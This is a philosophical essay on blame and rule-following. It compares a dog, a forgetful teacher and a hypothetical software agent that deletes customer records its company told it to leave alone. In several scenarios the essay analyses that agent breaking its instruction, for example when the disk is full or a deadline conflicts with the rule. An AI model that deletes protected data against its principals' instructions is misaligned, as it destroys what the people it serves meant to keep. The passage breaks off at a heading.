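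### Acting in line with a rule and following it

A chair complies with a library's ban on talking without following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 to explain what it means to accord with a rule. If the writer's rule is "add 2", continuing with 12 accords with it and continuing with 13 does not. But the numbers written so far also accord with countless other rules. An agent follows a particular rule only if its behaviour fits the rule and the rule plays some part in why the agent behaves that way.

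The software agent's past compliance is therefore weaker evidence if none of its earlier jobs gave it a reason to deal with the customer records. In that case, it complied with the instruction much as the chair complies with the ban on talking.

Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, uses Hart's tests to separate rules from mere habits. A group has a rule if its members criticise departures from the usual behaviour, accept a departure as a good reason for criticism, and regard the rule as binding. Musschenga drops the second test for animals, because giving reasons takes language, but thinks the other two can still apply. Animals can meet the first by showing disapproval without words. The third is harder to meet, because an animal that conforms only out of fear of punishment doesn't regard the rule as binding.

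Having access to a rule can't require accepting it in this way, at least for people. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only where there are cameras knows the limit, and is at fault for breaking it elsewhere. But fear of punishment makes it harder to tell which rule an agent has learned. If the dog leaves the food only to avoid a scolding, it may have learned when scoldings happen rather than what its owner meant by "leave it".

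### Whose rule was broken?

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a general version of this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer consistent with their past usage is 5. Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but it fits every sum the person has ever done. The sceptic argues that the person's dispositions don't rule it out either, because people are disposed to add only numbers of manageable size, and the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from addition only beyond that range. Kripke did not accept that nobody ever means anything, but he thought the challenge needed an answer.

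Kripke extended the point to machines in a long footnote and then in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) sets out in *Kripke on Functionalism*. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do rather than by what they are made of. One version compares the mind to a program that could run on different kinds of hardware. Kripke attacked the part of this comparison that looks safest, the idea that a physical machine definitely runs one program and not another.

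Suppose a device falls from the sky and gives the correct product for every pair of numbers anyone tries. Is it multiplying? The argument that its physical behaviour can't settle this goes as follows:

1. A real device has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so it won't give the correct product for every possible pair of numbers.
2. Its outputs therefore also fit other functions. One of them, "nultiplication", gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero for anything larger.
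3. The natural reply is that the device would always give the product if it didn't malfunction.
4. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what an object is supposed to do. Physics can tell us only that the device is malfunctioning *if* we treat it as running a particular program.
5. So we need to know which program to treat it as running, which is what we were trying to find out.

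Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, concludes that an apparent breakdown could be the normal operation of a machine that computes something else. People rarely notice this problem with ordinary computers because the designer's intentions settle what they are supposed to do. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual definition of computing a function survives Kripke's criticism and doesn't become circular when applied to physical machines. Even if Stabler is right, a machine may compute something other than what anyone wanted, and calling its behaviour a violation usually means that it departed from what someone wanted.

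For the software agent, that someone could be the developer who trained the language model, the company that wrote the instruction about customer records, or the employee who asked for the clear-out. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open.

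Appealing to the designer also works less well for a language model than for a pocket calculator, because developers train the model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They may have intended one rule and instilled another. Suppose the agent's behaviour follows the pattern "leave customer records alone unless the job is to free up space". All its earlier jobs fit both this pattern and the company's instruction. When it deletes the records, it breaks the company's rule but still follows its own pattern.

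The dog has a trainer, its owner, but no designer whose intentions could settle the matter. The owner meant "leave the food", but the dog may have learned "leave the food while someone is watching". If so, the dog breaks the owner's rule but follows its own when it eats the food after the owner turns away. There is less room for this doubt about the teacher, who shares a language with the school and could say which rule they thought they were following. Burgess notes that a sceptic would then ask what the teacher meant by those words, but the school has no reason to ask that.

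This ambiguity can make the principle look better supported than it is. The argument works only if the access, ability and breach premises all concern the same rule. If the dog had access to the narrow rule and broke only the wide one, each premise is true of some rule, but it doesn't follow that the dog neglected anything. The "demonstrably" condition therefore requires evidence about which rule the agent learned, and the best evidence is what it does when the candidate rules require different things. No set of tests could rule out every rival, but we criticise bookkeepers for their mistakes without first ruling out nultiplication. It should be enough to rule out the alternatives that training could plausibly have produced.

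### What it takes to apply a moral rule

"Leave the food" and "don't touch the customer records" are rules that somebody made. Moral rules, such as the rule against hurting people for no good reason, may require a different kind of access.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the common view that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. Himma divides the second capacity into four abilities:

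- understanding concepts such as good, wrong, obligatory and permissible;
- grasping at least the basic moral principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it;
- identifying the facts that make one rule relevant and another irrelevant;
- applying the rules correctly to paradigm cases, such as recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

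Himma thinks each of these probably presupposes consciousness, which is a separate dispute. Most items on the list have counterparts for ordinary rules. The software agent, for example, can't use its instruction unless it can identify which files are customer records. But the list doesn't explicitly require an agent to know *why* it is wrong to harm people. On a generous reading, someone could meet it by learning the principles from others and becoming good at using them.

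Alison Hills's account of moral understanding requires more. In Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, understanding why something is right or wrong means grasping the reasons for it, which takes six abilities. Applied to the rule that it is wrong to leave the beach without counting, because a child could be stranded, they are:

1. following someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explaining it in one's own words;
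3. concluding, from the fact that a child could be stranded, that it is wrong to leave without counting;
4. drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, such as whether to check a museum before locking it for the night;
5. giving the right reason when told that leaving without counting is wrong;
6. giving the right reason when told that locking the museum unchecked is wrong.

A person can know why something is wrong without having all six abilities. A new teacher might accept a colleague's word that skipping the count is wrong because it is dangerous, but still not know what to do at the museum. Hills thinks testimony can easily pass on knowledge, but that understanding usually takes practice.

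Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's account is too narrow. In her view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. People sometimes know that something is wrong without being able to explain why. This objection also matters for the software agent, because several of Hills's abilities involve producing or following explanations, which is what language models are best at. A test built on those abilities might favour articulate agents over those that know right from wrong but can't explain it.

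Hills uses her account mainly to explain moral credit. She cites Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. She adds a third who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right. Hills thinks this shopkeeper acts rightly, perhaps with good motives, but that the act has no moral worth because the shopkeeper didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right.

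Blame may not require understanding, however. If the third shopkeeper has been told that short-changing customers is wrong and starts doing it anyway, not really seeing why it is wrong is a poor defence. Hills allows that some people should take moral advice on trust. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's invented example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have accepted the word of the women who could recognise it. Peter may never understand the subtler cases, but he can still be at fault for ignoring people he had good reason to believe.

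### Knowing the rules without seeing the point

Peter at least cares about getting it right. Psychopaths are a harder case, because they can often state moral rules but seem unmoved by the suffering those rules are meant to prevent.

Much of the evidence comes from a task that psychologists first used with children. Children as young as three treat some rules, which psychologists call conventional, as depending on authority, and others, called moral, as independent of it (Levy 2013, *Psychopaths and blame*). They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says.

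The psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in a small sample of prisoners didn't reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They tended to say that breaking *any* of the rules was wrong, even if the authorities allowed it, whereas one would expect people who saw moral rules as mere conventions to say that hitting is fine with permission. Blair thought the prisoners were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Other researchers have pointed out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths regard every rule as moral.

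Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of wrongs and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, so the offenders could not simply condemn everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list.

Levy is not persuaded that this shows moral knowledge. He thinks the new instructions changed the task from saying what one thinks is wrong to predicting what most people think is wrong. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one might expect if people were working out how others use moral language. The part of the psychopathy score that measures emotional deficits did predict worse performance. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment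 in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is associated with differences both in people's own standards and in their understanding of society's.

Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned all the rules of a foreign community but doesn't regard them as binding. He then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. Levy says we should excuse the psychopath, who ignores no genuine moral reason in doing so. But when the same psychopath breaks a genuinely moral rule, nothing is different from their point of view, because in both cases they know the rule and see no special reason to obey it. Levy concludes that their ignorance seems to excuse them.

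The slave case may be too weak to support this conclusion. Refusing to hunt an escaped slave is right, so there is nothing to excuse, and the two acts differ in the respect that matters to the victim. Levy's better evidence is how psychopaths talk about harm. He quotes a rapist who recognised that his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he had been scared himself "and it wasn't unpleasant". This man knew the rule and the fact that makes rape so terrible for its victims, but apparently couldn't see that fact as a reason not to rape.

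Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame, not that they never deserve any. He concedes that they may grasp parts of morality that don't depend on distress, and that he has assumed, rather than shown, that blame should depend on the moral content of what someone intends. Some philosophers think it is enough for blame that psychopaths know their acts are against the rules, or that they show complete disregard for other people. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, suggests that psychopaths may understand moral concepts and simply be bad moral agents.

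The dispute suggests that access to a moral rule might require more than access to a house rule. A psychopathic teacher who knows about the head count and skips it has neglected a school rule, and a lack of empathy does not seem to excuse that. Whether the teacher is also to blame for not caring what happens to the pupils depends on whether blame requires the ability to see their safety as a reason to act. If it does, the principle counts too many agents as having access to moral rules, because an agent can state and correctly apply such a rule without that ability. The software agent might lack that ability too, and so might a person who has never hurt anyone.

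### When not knowing is an excuse

People can know a rule but not the facts that make it apply. If someone had saved the customer records under a misleading name, and no reasonable check would have revealed what they were, deleting them would break the instruction without being neglectful. American negligence law also excuses such ignorance if the person had no reason to know the facts.

The law less readily excuses ignorance of the rule itself, because if such ignorance always excused people, they would be safest never reading any rules. But a school's private rules differ from the criminal law, and outsiders can't be expected to guess them.

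Suppose a supply teacher joins the beach trip that morning. Nobody mentions the head count, and the handbook is in an office forty miles away. The rule is in force and easy to follow, but it isn't available to guide this teacher, so the access premise fails. The case is different for a permanent teacher who collected the handbook in September and never opened it, because that teacher knew the school had rules for trips, knew where to find them, and had months to read them.

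How hard someone should look for a rule seems to depend on how likely the rule is to exist, how easy it would be to find, and how much damage they could do without it. Someone about to delete thousands of files has more reason to look for instructions than someone about to rename one. Sceptics about negligence would say the permanent teacher is to blame only if they realised at some point that they ought to read the handbook and chose not to. On a capacity view like Hart's, it is enough that the teacher could and should have thought of reading it.

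The principle could apply to the unread handbook in two ways. One is that the teacher had no access to the head-count rule but broke another rule, to read the handbook. The teacher would then be no more at fault than every colleague who also left it unread but never took a class on a trip. The other is that a rule counts as available if the agent had good reason and a fair opportunity to look it up. This fits ordinary blame better, since the stranded pupil's parents would complain that the teacher didn't count the pupils, not that the teacher hadn't read the handbook. But agents can't look up every rule about when to look things up, so at some point they must already know that they should check.

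The supply teacher is also partly to blame. Any competent adult can work out, without a handbook, that one should check that all the children are on the bus before driving away from a beach with the tide coming in. Not knowing the school's rule excuses the teacher for breaking it, but not for failing to take care that anyone would know to take. Levy's psychopath, by contrast, already knows everything a handbook could contain, so looking up the rule wouldn't help.

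A software agent can often search for instructions, but a rule may be in a folder the agent has permission to open and still never enter the text it is working from. If the request for the clear-out told the agent to check that folder first, failing to do so resembles leaving the handbook unread. If nothing pointed the agent to the folder, its position is closer to the supply teacher's. The dog can't look anything up, so ignorance of a rule always excuses it, even if its owner has written the rule down.

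## Being able to follow a rule

Suppose the lock on a beach toilet jams with the teacher inside, and the bus leaves before anyone has counted the pupils. It would be unfair to tell the teacher afterwards that they should have counted them. Philosophers call the principle behind this "ought implies can", meaning that people ought to do something only if they are able to do it.

Not everyone accepts the slogan. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes moral failures that result from sheer inability to do what morality requires. In *Replies*, Fischer (2010) says he reconciles responsibility with determinism "by denying Ought-Implies-Can". But the principle's ability premise relies only on a weaker idea, that people are not to blame for breaking rules they can't follow. Someone could accept this and still hold that the trapped teacher broke the rule. Even the weaker idea needs an account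 of what "can" means.

### General and specific ability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two trained tennis players, one standing at the service line with a ball and racquet, and the other miles from a court with neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because she has everything she needs to serve. The trapped teacher, like the second player, has the general ability but not the specific one.

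A record of past head counts shows that the teacher has the general ability to count pupils. Blaming the teacher for missing today's count seems to require that the teacher also had the specific ability to do it today. The principle includes no argument for the step from general to specific ability, since its ability premise is only that the agent has shown it can follow the rule.

Even a general ability to follow a rule may be narrower than a record of compliance suggests. The philosopher Simon Kittle distinguishes global abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones. A player who can serve only on a good court, with little wind and no distractions, has a local ability. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six had the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability, because they had no control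 over the result. An agent could likewise build up a record of compliance partly by luck.

The time at which the agent had the ability also matters. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* (Storrs-Fox, 2025) discusses someone who jumps into a pit at 8:55 to avoid having to help at 9:00. They can't help at 9:00, but that is no excuse, because they could have helped if they hadn't jumped. Not every earlier opportunity counts, though. A driver who can't avoid hitting a pedestrian could have taken another road that morning, but had no way of foreseeing that the choice of road would matter.

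One traditional test, the conditional analysis, says that people are able to do something if they would do it if they tried. By this test the forgetful teacher was able to do the count, since it would have gone fine if the teacher had tried. But J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions. He tried and failed, so on the conditional analysis he lacked the ability. If Austin was right that he had it, the analysis is wrong as it stands, and people can fail at something even when they have the specific ability to do it. Some philosophers reply that the golfer had only a general ability to hole putts like that one. If they are right, and blame requires specific ability at the time, nobody is to blame for trying to follow a rule and failing, unless an earlier fault of theirs led to the failure.

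### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) sets out the account's main definitions. The account focuses on the "mechanism" behind an act (the kind of process that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation or an epileptic seizure). People have "guidance control" over an act if it comes from their own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons well enough. To test whether it does, we keep the mechanism fixed and ask what the person would have done if the reasons had been different.

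Responding to reasons involves both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn them into choices and actions. A teacher who can't see that a rising tide is a reason to count the pupils has a problem with receptivity, while a teacher who sees this but can't act on it has a problem with reactivity.

Fischer and Ravizza considered three standards for how responsive the mechanism must be:

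- Strong: whenever there was sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- Weak: there is at least one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it.
- Moderate: the person would recognise such reasons, including some moral ones, across an understandable range of situations, and would act on one in at least one situation.

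The strong standard is too demanding because it would excuse everyone who acts against reasons they recognise. For example, teachers who knowingly skip the count for no good reason have sufficient reason to do the count but don't act on it, so they would fail the standard and escape responsibility.

The weak standard is too lenient because of what Fischer and Ravizza call the "problem of strange patterns". *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates it with a shoplifter who meets the weak standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone buying a $50 concert ticket who would see that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Responding to several reasons doesn't necessarily solve the problem. McKenna imagines a woman whose willingness to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing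 a Beatles song or smells of garlic. She hardly recognizes the reasons for helping people.

The moderate standard therefore requires a person to recognize reasons in a pattern that would make sense to a sane interviewer who asked about it afterwards. Fischer and Ravizza call this regular receptivity. They require only weak reactivity, which means acting on a reason to do otherwise in at least one situation, because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". In their view, a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to all such reasons.

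Intuition gives some support for treating the two parts differently. Suppose a teacher would stay behind and count the pupils for a £1,000 bonus. This teacher seems able to stay behind and count, and so could do it for the pupils' safety. Recognising one reason seems less likely to carry over to recognising another. Someone can see that rain is a reason to leave the beach without seeing that the tide is a reason to count the pupils.

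If reactivity to one reason implies reactivity to any, the principle's inference from general to specific ability is much safer. A single past success, produced by the same mechanism, would show that the agent was able to act on any reason it recognised, including the one it ignored today.

### Fred and Tony

Mele's main objection involves Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't gone out for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, because fires frighten him even more. Fred therefore seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but Mele doubts that he is responsible for missing the wedding. Being able to leave to escape a fire doesn't seem to show that he had enough control to leave for a wedding.

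In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) maintain that Fred is morally responsible, in the sense that he is a candidate for praise and blame. They argue that his fear is strong but not irresistible, which distinguishes him from someone with an irresistible urge or someone whose brain another person controls. But they don't think he is blameworthy, and they suggest that a theory of blame could consider how drastic an incentive he would have needed.

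This answer is coherent, but it doesn't support the principle, under which the agent is culpable. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, Fred had enough control to be responsible for staying at home but doesn't deserve blame for it.

In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer says he is also open to strengthening the reactivity condition. He suggests "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions in the outer spheres might not be enough. Fred's reaction to a fire might then be too remote to show that he had sufficient control over missing the wedding. Fischer admits that the borders may be hard to locate.

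Todd and Tognazzini raise a parallel problem about receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friends. He recognises other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours as one. His record with everyone else is good enough to meet the moderate standard, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony fails the standard because such an odd pattern isn't understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

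Todd and Tognazzini's solution is to also require the same mechanism to be capable of recognising the reason that was actually present. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer takes a similar line about reactivity, saying that the mechanism must have the power to respond to the actual incentive. The principle needs a similar amendment. An agent must have shown that it can follow the rule in situations relevantly like this one, not just somewhere.

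### Ninety-five trials out of a hundred

Suppose the software agent does 100 clear-out jobs, each with the instruction to leave the customer records alone. On every job, it could free up space by deleting them. It complies on 95 jobs and deletes records on the other five.

In version A, the five lapses were scattered over ordinary jobs and had nothing obvious in common. In version B, the disk was full on five of the 100 jobs, and the agent deleted records on those five and no others.

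The agent complies on 95% of jobs in both versions. If every job carried an independent 5% chance of a lapse, the probability of a lapse on all five full-disk jobs would be 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. It is far more likely that the full disk made a difference. Version B therefore suggests that the agent can follow the instruction in ordinary conditions but not when the disk is full. If so, its lapses were not neglect. Its 95 successes are little evidence against this, because the disk wasn't full on any of those jobs.

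This calculation assumes that the investigators had a reason to single out full disks before they saw the results. People can find something in common among any five jobs if they search long enough. If the investigators noticed the pattern only afterwards, they should test it on new jobs.

The calculation also can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. A driver who speeds on all five roads without cameras and on none of the 95 roads with them has the same record as the agent in version B, but is able to slow down. The agent may instead have learned a rule with an exception for full disks.

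One way to test whether an agent can follow a rule is to keep the conditions in which the lapses happened and change the incentive. If the driver slows down on a road without cameras when a police car is behind, the driver is able to slow down there. If the software agent keeps deleting records from full disks however clear and emphatic the instruction is, it becomes more plausible that the agent can't comply. This is Fischer and Ravizza's reactivity test, applied in the conditions of the lapses. It doesn't fully solve the problem of Fred, since an agent might comply only in response to something as extreme as a fire.

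Even if we don't know the cause, we shouldn't blame the agent in version B under the principle, because nobody has ever seen it follow the rule when the disk was full. The driver is different because slowing down takes much the same skill on every road.

The 95% figure also depends on which jobs the investigators included. If half the jobs had involved full disks, the agent in version B would have complied only 50% of the time, with no change in its abilities. Storrs-Fox argues more generally, in an abstract in *Peer-Reviewed Publications*, that an ability's fallibility is not just the proportion of attempts that fail.

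In version A, by contrast, the agent complied on 95 similar jobs, which is good evidence that it could have complied on the five where it didn't. Those five lapses are therefore the strongest candidates for neglect.

### When an able agent slips

An agent that complies 95% of the time, with each trial independent of the others, has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 trials without a lapse. Over 100 trials, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So an agent can be able to follow a rule and still be likely to break it at least once over many trials. Nor do 20 trials without a lapse show that an agent is much more than 95% reliable, since a 95% reliable agent would do this more than a third of the time.

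*The fallibility paradox*, by Chandra Sripada, raises a difficulty for the view that every lapse by an able agent is culpable. It describes a woman who performs a fairly demanding mental task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, the processes that produce her actions are extremely reliable, and she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial. But she is human, so she will inevitably make a few errors. Sripada argues that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's must hold her responsible for those errors, which seems wrong.

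Even if she could have avoided each error individually, it doesn't follow that she could have avoided them all. If every lapse deserves blame, she is practically certain to deserve blame at some point, however hard she tries.

Storrs-Fox presents a stronger challenge to the principle. Someone secretly puts a drug in Krishani's coffee that slows her reactions. A pedestrian runs in front of her car and she hits him. If the drug made it impossible for her to avoid him, she is not responsible, and the obvious explanation is that she couldn't have done otherwise. Now suppose the drug made her only slightly less reliable at avoiding pedestrians. She was still able to avoid this one, but her ability failed and she hit him. Storrs-Fox thinks she still isn't responsible, because in both versions the drug "impelled" her to act as she did.

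If this is right, even specific ability isn't enough for culpability. Krishani knew she shouldn't hit pedestrians, was able to avoid this one, and failed to. Yet she did nothing she could be blamed for.

Most lapses don't involve a secret drug, but some may be more like Krishani's than they appear. Storrs-Fox points out that even simple actions depend on long sequences of mental steps, many of which people barely control. Errors can come from random variation in neural activity or from attention going to the wrong thing. A teacher who forgets to do a count because of such errors could have the same 95% record as one who forgets because they don't care about the pupils.

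Changing the stakes may help to separate neglect from a limit on memory. Suppose a teacher forgets one head count in 20 on museum trips but never forgets on trips to the beach. The teacher can evidently remember more reliably when it seems to matter, so it is reasonable to call the museum lapses neglect, though perhaps not very serious neglect. If the teacher forgets one count in 20 however much is at stake, the lapses look more like a limit on the teacher's memory.

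A teacher who knows about this limit might still be at fault for doing nothing about it. If a colleague with the same 5% chance of forgetting agreed to help, and their lapses were independent, both would forget on only one trip in 400. The colleague's help is less useful if both teachers tend to forget for the same reason, such as rushing to catch the bus.

So not every lapse by an able agent is culpable, and the score alone can't show which ones are.

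### Difficulty and fair opportunity

Following a rule can be hard without being impossible. *Capacity and Culpability* (Manwaring, 2019) defends the view that incapacities reduce culpability when they make people *less able* to do what a norm requires. On this view, blame can vary by degree, whereas the principle only separates agents that can follow the rule from those that can't.

Difficulty is also different from unreliability. Storrs-Fox notes that throwing a dart at the bullseye takes little effort but often fails, while cooking a three-course meal may take a lot of effort but usually succeeds. Missing the bullseye is often bad luck, but failing to produce the meal is more likely to mean that the cook didn't make the effort. We then need to ask whether it was fair to expect that effort.

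Fatigue can make a simple task harder and people less reliable at doing it. Suppose a teacher spent the night before the trip in hospital with a sick child, and the school then refused to find a replacement. The teacher may be physically able to count, but has had a much less fair opportunity than usual to remember, and Hart's view also takes this into account. A teacher who was up all night at a party has the same difficulty on the beach but a much weaker excuse, because this teacher, like the person who jumped into the pit, could have foreseen and avoided the problem.

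Temptation is harder to assess because it is difficult to tell whether someone who gave in could have resisted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes impaired control in addiction, in which people sincerely want to cut down or quit but can't get themselves to do so. Fischer and Ravizza would excuse someone whose urge was irresistible, provided that they weren't responsible for the addiction, but would treat someone with a strong but resistible urge much like Fred. It is similarly difficult to tell whether a dog that takes a sausage could have resisted it.

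Fischer's example of responsibility without blame is a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. She acts under considerable coercion, though not compulsion. Fischer acknowledges that the example is contentious, but thinks it is at least plausible that the woman is responsible for doing something wrong but not blameworthy.

Conflicting rules can take away a fair opportunity to comply even when each rule is easy to follow. Suppose the employee tells the software agent to free up 200 gigabytes by noon, but deleting everything except the customer records would free only 50. The agent may have met deadlines and left the records alone many times before, but this time it can't do both. Testing the two rules separately would show that the agent can follow each, so under the principle it would be culpable whichever it broke.

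If the company had made clear that protecting the records came first, the agent would have much less excuse for deleting them. It could have freed up 50 gigabytes and reported that the target was impossible. Without a clear priority, the conflict may leave no acceptable option. The Philosophers' Magazine essay describes dilemmas of this kind, in which people must fail one way or another, and argues that people can sometimes be responsible for failures they could not avoid. That may explain why people feel guilty after such choices, but it is a poor reason to call the agent neglectful, because no amount of care would have let it follow both rules.

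### Could it have done otherwise?

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, the teacher was always going to forget the count and, in one sense, couldn't have done otherwise. If blame requires the ability to do otherwise in that sense, nobody is ever to blame.

The worry is easier to see in software, because a deterministic program does exactly the same thing whenever developers rerun it from exactly the same starting state. Suppose the software agent is deterministic, and one of its scattered lapses in version A happened on job 37. It would delete the records again on every exact rerun of job 37. If we describe the conditions in this much detail, every lapse in version A is like those in version B, because the agent always fails under those conditions. No agent that lapsed could then have complied.

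Compatibilists believe that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they disagree about why. Some say people can do otherwise in the sense that matters for responsibility. On the conditional analysis, for example, the teacher could have counted because they would have counted if they had tried. This can be true even if the past determined that they wouldn't try.

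Others, including Fischer, deny that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Fischer thinks it requires only what he calls guidance control, not regulative control, which involves real access to alternatives. He draws on a kind of example introduced by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In Fischer's version, Randy decides to spend his Sunday afternoons campaigning for Obama. If he had been about to decide to watch football instead, someone would have intervened and caused him to choose campaigning. Randy decides to campaign on his own, so nobody intervenes. He had no alternative, but he still seems responsible for his choice.

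Randolph Clarke objects that the unused intervention plays no part in producing Randy's decision, whereas in a deterministic world the causes that make an act inevitable also produce it. Fischer concedes the difference but argues that if a lack of alternatives doesn't remove responsibility in Randy's case, his opponents need to explain why it would when it results from determinism. He doesn't claim that this argument is decisive, and Storrs-Fox reports that philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's examples succeed.

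Randomness wouldn't obviously help either. Language models often generate each word partly at random, so an agent built on one might behave differently on two runs of the same job. But Fischer argues that the mere possibility of a different outcome is not control. If a random number determined whether the agent deleted the records, it would be odd to blame the agent more because the number could have been different.

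A compatibilist can also explain why an exact rerun of job 37 is the wrong test. In Fischer's view, what matters is whether the mechanism that produced the act had the general power to respond to the reason that was present, not whether the agent had the "all-in" power to act differently with every detail fixed. Repeated trials can provide evidence about that general power. They should hold fixed anything that changes the reasons or makes the rule harder to follow, such as a full disk or a conflicting deadline, and let irrelevant details vary. It won't always be obvious which details are irrelevant, and metaphysics alone doesn't seem able to settle it. Manwaring argues the same about who counts as incapable when the purpose is to decide who is culpable.

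Determinism therefore gives no special reason to excuse a program. If human brains are also deterministic, any excuse it gives the software agent applies to the teacher too. Fischer thinks automata and most nonhuman animals lack guidance control, but that claim is about the kind of control they have, not about determinism. Gudmunsen (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that artificial agents could respond to moral reasons without being responsible, because designed systems generally lack autonomy.

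## Whether it matters what the agent is made of

Suppose engineers replace the teacher at the beach, and the replacement also leaves without counting the pupils. The replacement could be a copy of the teacher with silicon parts instead of neurons, each doing exactly what the original neuron did. It could be a robot that behaves just as the teacher would but feels nothing. Or it could be an ordinary human assembled last week and given a character and false memories of training college.

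"Regardless of implementation" could cover differences in material, mechanism and history. The silicon copy is made of a different material from the teacher, the unfeeling robot works by a different mechanism, and the newly assembled human has a different history. Under the principle, none of these differences affects blame, but a good argument for ignoring material may not justify ignoring mechanism or history.

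### The argument from capacities

The case for ignoring material comes from functionalism, the view of the mind that Kripke attacked. Applied to culpability, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an agent can be culpable depends only on its capacities, such as recognising reasons and acting on them.
2. What makes something a capacity of a certain kind is what it does, so different materials can realise the same capacity.
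3. So two agents with the same capacities are equally open to blame, whatever they are made of.

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared moral responsibility to addition in a 2008 blog post. He argued that an adding machine could be built from Lego, ant trails or rolling ping-pong balls as well as from logic gates, and that anyone who dismissed the result as "artificial addition" would misunderstand what addition is. *Seq Rerun Causality and Moral Responsibility* later reopened the post for discussion.

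The argument works well for the silicon copy. It is less decisive about the unfeeling robot, because some philosophers deny that anything without feelings could have all the capacities that culpability requires. It also does not settle the case of the newly assembled human, because someone could reject the first premise and say that how an agent acquired its capacities matters too.

Even philosophers who deny that today's machines can be responsible rarely object to what the machines are made of. Keshet allows that the kind of meaning machines lack may have a physical basis. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) suspects that only beings with biological bodies can feel, but in her argument the body matters because feeling may require it. She accepts that robots might have values of their own if they became sentient.

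### Asking less of a moral agent

One way to count machines as moral agents is to relax the criteria. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. The agent has to be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).

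Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Someone who looks only at a computer's voltages will find no agent there, but might find one by looking at its instructions and files. Sullins (2006) points out in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that people also stop looking like agents if an observer considers only the mechanical operations of their bodies.

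Morality then becomes a threshold on whatever the observer measures. For the software agent, the measure could be the number of customer records it deletes, with a threshold of zero. Floridi and Sanders call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it.

This resembles the breach premise and shows how little a breach establishes. Suppose a teacher strands one pupil in a thirty-year career because a child from another school slipped into the line. If the observer measures only stranded pupils, that teacher counts as evil. The verdict is milder than it sounds because Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. According to Véliz, they hold that an agent is accountable for whatever it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. She objects that identifying a moral agent already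 means identifying someone to praise or blame. The principle's conclusion is about blame, so a notion of agency that leaves blame out can't support it, whoever is right about the term.

### Semler's robot

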